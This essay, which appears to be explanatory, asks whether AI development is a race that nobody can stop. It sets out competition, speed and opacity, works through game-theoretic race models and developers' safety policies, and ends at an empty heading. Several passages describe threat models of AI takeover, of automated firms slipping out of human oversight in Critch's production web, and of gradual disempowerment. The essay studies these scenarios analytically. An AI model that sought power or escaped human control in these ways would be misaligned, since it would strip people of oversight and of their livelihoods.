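# Could AI development become a self-accelerating process that no one controls? The arguments from competition, speed and opacity

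## What does it mean to say that no one steers AI development?

Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time are called frontier developers. There are only a few, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Each has a chief executive, a board and a budget, and is subject to the laws of at least one country, so many people make decisions about AI development. But critics of the industry, and a fair number of people inside it, claim that these decisions do not give anyone control over AI development as a whole. They say it follows a path that no company, government or group chose and that none of them can now change.

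To say that no one steers AI development means that no actor or group can stop, slow or redirect it as a whole, on purpose and in time. Stopping, slowing and redirecting are separate tests of the claim. Redirecting could mean, for example, moving towards narrow medical tools and away from general-purpose agents. A slowdown caused by a recession or an earthquake at a chip factory would not count as steering, because no one chose it, and neither would a halt that came after the harm. "Steering" is more exact here than "control", since a company can have full control of its product but none over the race it is in.

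A bank run fails all three tests, although everyone in it acts by choice. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with $1,000 each, and it has lent out most of the money and kept $20,000 in cash. On an ordinary day three or four people withdraw money, and the bank has enough cash to pay them. But if a rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble, each depositor knows that the first twenty people at the counter will get all their money and that the rest may wait months for whatever the loans bring in. So everyone hurries to the counter, even those who think the rumour is false. Nobody wants the bank to fail, but no single depositor could save it by staying at home.

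Someone outside the queue can still intervene in a bank run. A central bank can lend the cash, and a government can remove the reason to queue by guaranteeing deposits. The claim that no one steers a process therefore describes a particular arrangement at a particular time, and a new institution can make it false. With AI, it is hard to find anyone outside the competition. Governments are the obvious candidates, but the ones that matter most here are also competing with one another.

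### How developers make a frontier model

Where anyone could intervene depends on how companies build these systems. A model starts as a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the parameters, or weights) that together turn an input into a prediction. The numbers are random at first. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network trillions of fragments of text and code. The network predicts the next fragment, and a program compares the prediction with the actual one and adjusts the numbers so that the prediction would have been slightly better. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any text and has learned much of what its training data contained, but it does not yet follow instructions reliably.

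Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as answering a question or repairing a piece of software, and receives a score from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether the repaired program runs. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agents, which are systems that carry out long chains of actions on a computer with little supervision, get much of their skill from this stage. No engineer writes the rules that the finished model follows. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes the method as repeatedly modifying random systems towards desired behaviour, which leaves developers unable to understand the resulting mechanisms. This is the main source of opacity, meaning that nobody, including the developer, knows a trained model's internal workings or its full range of behaviour.

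Before release, staff and sometimes outside assessors test what the model can do, including whether it has dangerous capabilities, and try to provoke bad behaviour. These tests cover only a sample of the model's possible behaviour. The developer then offers the model as a chat product, sells access to other firms, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. It can withdraw a product, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Staff may also use a model inside the company well before the public sees it, and a rule that governs only release does not cover that use.

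AI development takes compute. Strictly, the word means the amount of calculation, but people also use it for the chips, data centres and electricity that perform the calculation. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or several weeks of work for thousands of specialised chips. Many proposals for slowing AI down begin with compute because buildings full of chips are expensive, conspicuous and countable, while ideas and software spread easily.

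### The argument, step by step

The case that nobody steers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. **Competition.** A developer or country that slows down loses ground to rivals that do not.
2. **Speed.** Gains in AI capability help to produce further gains, at a pace that outruns the institutions meant to respond.
3. **Opacity.** Nobody understands the systems well enough to know when to stop.
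4. **Conclusion.** So the situation sets the path of AI development, and nobody's choice does.

Testimony from close to the industry supports the competition premise. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026), Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both held back. According to Martin, neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage of it.

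The speed premise contains two claims. The stronger is that the results of AI development speed up further development, so the process becomes harder to stop the longer it runs. Whether this is true of AI research is partly a mathematical question about how much each round of progress helps the next. The weaker claim does not require this feedback. As AI Impacts set out the reasoning, people need time to make choices that are better than random, so if events come fast enough, they meaningfully decide less and less of what happens. The group also notes, however, that AI may speed up the processes through which people take part in decisions. That is possible, but faster drafting tools would not by themselves make a legislature vote sooner.

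Senior people at AI companies acknowledge that their systems are opaque. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote of something "fiendishly complex" inside AI systems that their makers can neither fully explain nor predict (Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable, according to the Cyprus Mail. AI Impacts records a decent reply to the opacity premise, which is that people have long used and improved biological products without a deep grasp of the mechanisms. But brewers and cattle breeders had generations to notice mistakes, so the reply is weaker to the extent that the speed premise is true.

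Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that nobody can change the situation itself. The competition premise is about a party that slows down alone, and it leaves open what happens if rivals slow down together. The opacity premise shows that nobody can pick out the right moment to stop, but people could still stop without knowing when that moment is. People who say that no one steers AI development may be making either of two quite different claims, depending on how much of the further assumption they accept.

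The weak version is that nobody today could reliably stop, slow or redirect AI development in time, though better laws, agreements or technical tools might give somebody that power. The strong version is that steering is impossible because no arrangement within reach would work. A single deliberate, timely slowdown across the whole industry would refute the strong version but not necessarily the weak one, since one success would not show that anyone could do it reliably. A list of failed attempts supports the weak version well and the strong one only a little.

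Some defenders of the strong version are quite cheerful about it. "The future of AI is already written", a post by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. In its view, attempts at steering delay the arrival but do not change the destination. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied in *Technocalvinism* (2025) that total technological determinism is false and that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. A milder form of the Mechanize view seems to be widespread. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if the technology can be invented, somebody eventually will invent it. Even if that is right, it does not determine when or in what form the technology arrives, and by the definition above, someone who could deliberately delay it would be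 steering. The belief also tends to confirm itself, since developers who think restraint is futile have no reason to try it.

### Takeover, misuse and structural risk

The claim that no one steers AI development resembles two better-known fears. One is that an AI system acquires aims of its own and seizes power. This would be a failure of alignment, the degree to which a system's behaviour and aims match what its developers intend. The other is misuse, in which a person directs a capable system at a harmful end, such as building a weapon. Development could escape everyone's steering even if every AI system obeyed its operators and every operator meant well, just as a bank run can happen without a faulty vault or a thief. But takeover and misuse both become more likely if nobody can hold back a model that is not ready.

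The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe gave this kind of danger its usual name, structural risk, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Most analysts at the time sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last link in a causal chain, either the system that malfunctioned or the person who abused it. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the environment people act in and the incentives they face. Structural risk comes from the situation actors are in, even when nobody misuses AI and no component fails.

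Their way of telling the categories apart is to imagine a change in one agent. Make the malicious user benign, or the careless engineer careful, and an accident or a misuse may well not happen. In a structural case the level of risk stays roughly where it was. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical illustration is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to widen a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. The trains worked as their builders intended. (Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.)

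They also argue that some apparent accidents have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The case supports the structural argument but does not clearly pass their own test, because the pedestrian would probably have lived if one team had left the brake on. Incentives explain why such decisions recur, but the people who made this one are still responsible for it.

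The same caution applies to the claim about AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. A company can find that suggestion comfortable. Real disasters tend to mix malice, incompetence and bad incentives, and a structural explanation of one part does not excuse the others.

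Structural risk also gets less attention from developers than its size would suggest. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls structural risks "a much bigger category" and says each one often needs its own approach, but it concentrates on misuse and misalignment. This focus is understandable, since a developer can retrain its own model but cannot by itself change the competition it is in. However, it leaves open who is responsible for dealing with that competition.

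### The history of the idea

The worry is much older than computers. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the pen name Cellarius. Butler suggested that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, and so unintentionally breed their own successors. He wrote that the machines were gaining ground "day by day" and that the outcome was only a matter of time. His remedy was to destroy every machine immediately. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he argued, that proved people's servitude to machines had already begun.

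Parts of the letter are plainly a joke (Butler looks forward to a fertile union between two steam engines), but people have long repeated its closing argument, which is a bad one. Butler tested only whether society could scrap all its machines. A society that cannot do that may still be able to ban one machine and delay another.

The speed premise goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he observed that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its standard form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better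 machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

Good opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought that one would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. His mistake about the date does little to discredit his reasoning, but it is a reason for caution about forecasts of this kind. His condition that the machine be docile matters most for steering, because if the explosion is as fast as he imagined, people will have to steer beforehand or rely on the machine's help.

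*Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) uses the term "technological drift" for what happens when many technologies, each adopted for narrow reasons, interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, saw this as the defensible core of a belief held by many serious people, that technology was out of control, which he called "patently bizarre" on its surface. One of his examples is the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders at Sevettijärvi in Finland. A schoolteacher brought in the first snowmobile for fishing trips, and herders adopted the machines because they made the annual roundup much faster. The herders then gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals tame. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups strained pregnant females, and many families could not afford the machines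 and had to sell their stock. A highly egalitarian society became hierarchical almost overnight. Winner wrote that the Skolts "never knew what hit them", although they had known exactly what they wanted the snowmobile for.

Winner also described a mechanism that he called the technological imperative. Whoever adopts a technology must also supply everything it needs to work, and those supplies have their own requirements. He took an example from the historian David Landes's account of the industrial revolution. Textile machines needed steam engines, steam engines needed coal and iron, and moving coal and iron required railways, which used more iron. Demand compounds in this way without the machines having a will, and people who freely made one choice find themselves committed to a long series of others.

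Winner granted that people choose and direct many technical changes. He attributed the rest to both a real process in the world and people's readiness to let it run. He also reported the economist Seymour Melman's objection that people may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of runaway weapons distracts from the officials who order them. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, had already offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime.

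*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, combined concerns about competition and opacity. It described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that no one, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. The letter, which eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Despite its alarmed wording, the letter belongs with the weak version of the argument, because it said that society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning, and could do so again.

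The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. A year later, according to the Cyprus Mail, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI called for slower development, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each laboratory should set its own pace and President Trump said that any slowdown would benefit only China.

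## Why would a developer that wants to slow down keep going?

The chief executives who called for slower AI development in September 2026 didn't need anyone's permission to slow down their own companies. Anthropic and OpenAI may well see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, as Connor Martin suggested, but whether they are in one depends on how much speed helps a developer win, how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be and how much it trusts its rivals. If these factors were somewhat different, the same developer would do better by slowing down.

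### A race between two developers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two developers are racing to build a very capable system, and each can be careful or fast. Winning is worth 10 to a developer and losing is worth 2. A fast developer beats a careful one 90% of the time, and if both choose the same speed, their chances are equal. Speed also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hit both developers, from 2% if both are careful to 10% if one is fast and 12% if both are.

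Suppose each developer values a catastrophe at −10. If both are careful, each has an even chance of a prize of 10 or 2, averaging 6, and a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The expected payoff is 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 10 = 5.68. If one developer switches to fast while its rival stays careful, its average prize rises to 9.2 but its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 90%, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 9.2 − 0.1 × 10 = 7.28. The same calculation gives the rest of the table, including the payoffs when a catastrophe counts as −40.

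| Value of a catastrophe | Own choice | Payoff if the rival is careful | Payoff if the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Careful | 5.68 | 1.52 |
| −10 | Fast | 7.28 | 4.08 |
| −40 | Careful | 5.08 | −1.48 |
| −40 | Fast | 4.28 | 0.48 |

At −10, each developer does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast and get 4.08 each, although both would prefer the 5.68 they would get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because a developer that believes its rival's promise gains by breaking its own.

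At −40, a developer facing a careful rival does better to stay careful (5.08 against 4.28), because the extra risk now outweighs the better odds of winning. Against a fast rival, it still does better to go fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may run off after a hare. Mutual care and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the developers end up with depends on how much they trust each other. With these numbers, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than about 71% likely to be careful too.

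The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once a catastrophe counts as a loss of more than 30. Beyond a loss of about 138, care is better even against a fast rival, so neither developer races. Mutual care would also be stable if a fast developer beat a careful one only 60% of the time, even if a catastrophe counted as a loss of just 10. So competition forces developers to race only when speed is valuable enough and they either don't fear a catastrophe much or don't trust each other much.

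One unworried developer is enough to start the race. If one developer values a catastrophe at −10 and the other at −40, the unworried one goes fast whatever the other does. The worried one can see this, so it goes fast too and gets 0.48, instead of the 5.08 it would have got if both had been careful. This is probably the best short explanation of why a developer that wants to slow down might keep going. Companies may also put too small a figure on a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than everything it has, and most of the harm would fall on people outside it.

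Some writers assume the prisoner's dilemma from the start. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, argues that AI development meets five conditions for a coordination failure that resists the usual solutions. One condition is that racing is each developer's best choice whatever the others do. In the example, this stops being true when developers fear a catastrophe enough. Dasdan also considers repetition, the usual way out of the dilemma. Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish cheating in later rounds, but only if they are patient, can see what the others do and expect the game to continue. Developers release new models often, so the game does repeat. But if they believe that one of those releases will settle the race for good, the threat of later punishment does little to deter cheating.

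*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more careful model with the same three regions as the example. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing course alone. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but it does not always rule out racing, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

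### Why better information can make a race more dangerous

In the example, developers could choose only between careful and fast. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let them choose how careful to be, and asked what happens as they learn more about one another. Their model, which most later work starts from, has four parts:

1. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
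2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Every bit of safety therefore costs the same amount of progress.
3. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
4. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity. At an enmity of 0 it does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

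If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level. A team that cuts safety slightly is a little more likely to win, but a win it might have had anyway becomes more dangerous. These effects balance when the safety level equals µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because when teams differ widely in capability, a small cut in safety rarely decides who wins.

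If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be safe while weak ones take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. The runner-up could win by taking fewer precautions, and the leader can deter it only by cutting its own safety to 0.3. The leader then wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6.

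The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for a few cases:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Even Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that ignorance is always the safest condition and public knowledge is often the most dangerous. This is because when teams know only their own strength, a reckless winner has to be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everything is public, a strong leader also cuts corners whenever another team is close behind. The exception is the last row, where enmity and µ are low and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

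Most of this depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption by adding luck. A state with a higher score is more likely to win but may still lose, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a given lead improves its odds. The model approaches the older one as decisiveness rises without limit. As decisiveness falls towards zero, nobody cuts corners, because doing so hardly improves the odds of winning.

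With this addition, public knowledge is now more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the crossover comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because rivals who know they are far apart can compete less hard. They illustrate this with the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, which rested partly on a false belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When they also assume that the loser's system can cause harm, the race becomes more dangerous still, because neither side gets the full benefit of its own caution. That assumption is closer to the situation in AI, where several developers train and use similar models at once.

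Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide how advanced their systems are. This seems to contradict the 2013 result, but information serves a different purpose in each model. In the 2013 model, teams choose once and learn only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other, so information also helps them catch a rival that breaks a mutual slowdown. The longer firms can hide new capabilities, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before anyone responds. A public ranking of who is ahead may therefore intensify a race, while inspections of whether everyone is keeping to an agreed pace may ease it, though in practice the same disclosure will often have both effects.

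Economists have also tried to estimate how much one developer could achieve by slowing down alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three adopt the same limit on the share of computing power used to make models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Forcing every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting speed, still leaves a risk of about 54%.

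These figures deserve much less confidence than their precision suggests. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the companies in the model would race at the assumed speed, which means the model cannot be evidence that companies do race. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, competition for the prize explains less of the gap between racing and the common limit, and the companies' disregard for the danger they impose on others explains more. The qualitative result about acting alone seems more reliable, because it assumes only that a company's rivals still see a prize worth winning.

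### Company safety rules that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies are better evidence of what developers expect from one another than theoretical models are. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly when all capabilities are public, taking as much care as its lead allows.

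OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and guarding against them. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions are that OpenAI first confirm that the risks have changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

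There is a reasonable argument for such a clause, since holding back a dangerous system prevents little additional harm if a similar one is already on the market. In the two-developer example, a company that goes fast alone raises the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 10%, but one that joins a rival already going fast raises it only from 10% to 12%. However, every company can apply the same reasoning. If several companies have a clause like this, one careless release can lower the requirements at all of them, and each company judges for itself whether a rival's release was dangerous enough to trigger the clause.

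The policies show that two of the leading developers, both of which say publicly that AI could be catastrophic, were unwilling to promise to be careful regardless of what others do. A developer with little trust in its rivals would likely behave this way in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. But the policies do not prove that competition leaves companies no choice, because a company that wanted to go faster for profit could write the same clause and blame its rivals.

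Outside specialists also take the danger seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating severity only for risks in their own field. Competitive dynamics, a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity. It shared the top of the list with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

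If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6% on average. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate fell to 7%. This was one of the largest drops for any risk in the study, and it suggests that the panel did not regard the race as inevitable. One participant thought that "only a little bit of coordination" was needed, and proposed that developers set up a mutual insurance company through which they would police each other. (The same participant was less sure that anything similar would work between countries.)

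However, Saeri and colleagues did not specify the pragmatic efforts and left the experts to imagine them, so the 7% is not an estimate for any actual policy. They also warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good track record do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The exact percentages therefore mean little. A more useful finding is that the experts assigned responsibility mainly to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition puts pressure on both groups, because developers that fear falling behind have a reason to lobby for weaker regulation. They cite reporting on Anthropic's dropped pledge and an analysis of OpenAI's framework as examples of self-regulation that may fail.

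### The race to the top

Competition gives developers a reason to protect their customers, and some people in the industry cite this when they dispute that it pushes safety down. A bank or a hospital does not want an AI system that leaks its records or deletes its files, so a developer with a good reputation can charge more or win customers from its rivals. This probably explains a good deal of the safety work that companies do, but the incentive covers only dangers that fall on the customer. Precautions against a catastrophe protect everyone, including the customers of less careful firms, so no single buyer has much reason to pay extra for them.

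Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more ambitious argument, which he calls the race to the top. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that a company can set an example its rivals feel pressure to follow, because employees, customers and the public start asking them why they aren't doing the same. The company loses its advantage when rivals copy it, but the whole industry is then safer. If this is right, a developer that cares about safety does more good by competing at the front than by leaving the race.

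Some evidence supports this argument. Three months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind followed with a similar document in May 2024. The timing does not prove that Anthropic's example caused the others to act, since governments were asking developers for safety policies at about the same time. Still, such policies hardly existed in early 2023 and were common among leading developers little more than a year later.

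The practices that spread were mostly those that put developers at little disadvantage, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and publishing rules about the results. Promising to stop if safeguards fell short put a developer at greater risk of losing the race. Rivals' example did not keep Anthropic from withdrawing that promise, and by then OpenAI had already written a clause that let it relax its own requirements in response to a less careful competitor. Two companies are a small sample, but the sequence fits the payoff example, in which care spreads easily when it barely reduces a developer's chance of winning and needs trust when it reduces that chance a lot. A race to the top may therefore do the most good by making safety less of a competitive disadvantage, for instance when developers share methods that their rivals can adopt without falling behind.

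The remaining reply is that a developer well ahead of the others can use part of its lead for safety and still finish first. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety rises with its lead. Developers do sometimes use time this way. According to Axios, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. But the time available is limited by how close the others are, and a company can use it only if it knows that it is ahead and would rather be safe than extend its lead. Anthropic's revised policy reflects the same limit by tying a pause to a significant lead.

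A large lead also does not necessarily make the developer in second place careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Emery-Xu and colleagues model when states deploy risky technologies. In their model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up, but if hostility is strong, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' position in the race and their rivals' earlier moves shaped whether they chose unsafe development. After controlling for those factors, participants' general appetite for risk did not significantly predict their choice. People playing a simplified game are a poor stand-in for a company's board, but the result is a reason to doubt that more cautious leaders would be enough to slow a company that is losing.

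## What happens to companies and states that refuse to compete?

Some developers' leaders would refuse to race even if they stood to gain from it, because they think it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives. But their refusal may not slow the industry much, since the companies that carry on can pick up the customers, investors and researchers that the others gave up. Competition tends to leave in place the companies, states or practices that compete best, regardless of what anyone wants, and this tendency is called selection pressure.

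Suppose ten companies each have a tenth of a market. Nine are cautious and grow by 10% a year, while the tenth cuts corners and grows by 60%. The tenth company has 42% of the market after five years and 82% after ten, even though the other nine are all still in business and none has become less cautious.

Trust could slow some versions of the race between two developers, but here the nine companies already trust each other, and their trust makes no difference. Someone has to change what the tenth company gains by cutting corners, for example by making it pay for the damage it causes.

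The size of the advantage matters a great deal. If the careless company grew by 15% a year instead of 60%, it would need about fifty years to reach half the market, and a lawsuit, a scandal or a new invention would probably disrupt the trend long before then. But selection can act before companies fail, because investors can move their money within weeks and a board can replace a chief executive whose company is falling behind.

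### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described processes of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). He calls them robust agent-agnostic processes. "Agent-agnostic" means that it doesn't matter who carries out each step, and "robust" means that the process continues when some participants drop out or resist. His main example is a story about what he calls a production web, which goes roughly like this:

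1. Several software companies sell AI tools that study a firm's finances and communications and recommend more profitable decisions.
2. Firms that let the tools decide directly turn out to be faster than firms that wait for a manager's approval. The tools replace managers and eventually chief executives.
3. The automated firms trade more and more with one another, because they can agree deals at a speed that human-run firms can't match.
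4. People can no longer follow what these firms are doing. The firms gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

If one of the software companies disappeared, its competitors would sell to its customers instead. If the first manufacturer to automate its management disappeared, the next one to do so would take its place. A manufacturer that insists on human managers loses orders to faster rivals and is driven out of the market. The outcome doesn't depend on any single firm, so putting better people in charge of one would change very little.

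Refusing to compete has a different effect if only one company can carry out some step. If every automated factory needed a part that only one company made, that company could halt the process by refusing to sell it. AI development is close to this situation, because the Dutch company ASML makes practically all the machines that print the most advanced chips. A process may therefore be agent-agnostic at most steps but depend on a single firm at another.

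The end of Critch's story is less convincing than the beginning. The automated firms presumably still have human shareholders, who also need water, and well-aligned AI systems ought to warn them. A shareholder who ordered one firm to stop would lose money and save hardly any water, but a government could ration water for every firm at once. So the disaster would happen only if governments were too slow, too dependent on the firms or too busy competing with one another to act.

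### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, try to explain why governments might fail in this way. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
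3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A rich industry can influence the law, for instance, and the new law can make it richer.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

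Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the second claim, which is the most important, with a cup of coffee. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and none of them has to care about the person who drinks it. The drinker has money mainly because an employer needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and labour has received around 60% of national income for more than a century. If AI did most jobs more cheaply, wages would shrink, and the same markets would efficiently serve whoever still had money to spend.

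A state that relies on taxing wages needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and willing to work, and they can threaten it with a general strike because nobody else can do their work. If AI could do that work and the state could fund itself by taxing AI companies instead, it would have much less reason to give its citizens a say.

A firm or government that foresees a loss of control can't easily opt out, because competition selects against those that do. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to those that hand decisions to AI. Employers also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few equivalent obligations for AI. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and the resulting shortage of workers will make AI more necessary.

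People might live well for a long time on dividends or a basic income while their share of economic decisions fell towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues warn that strong growth could hide the decline. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

Some evidence links the source of a state's income to how it treats its citizens. Many governments that get most of their income from oil are autocracies. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions can apparently outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for half a century and in a country that still needs its workers. People would therefore probably lose bargaining power if AI replaced most of their work, but it is much less certain that they would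 lose everything. For that to happen, voters would have to leave the rules on tax and ownership alone while they could still change them.

### Competition between states

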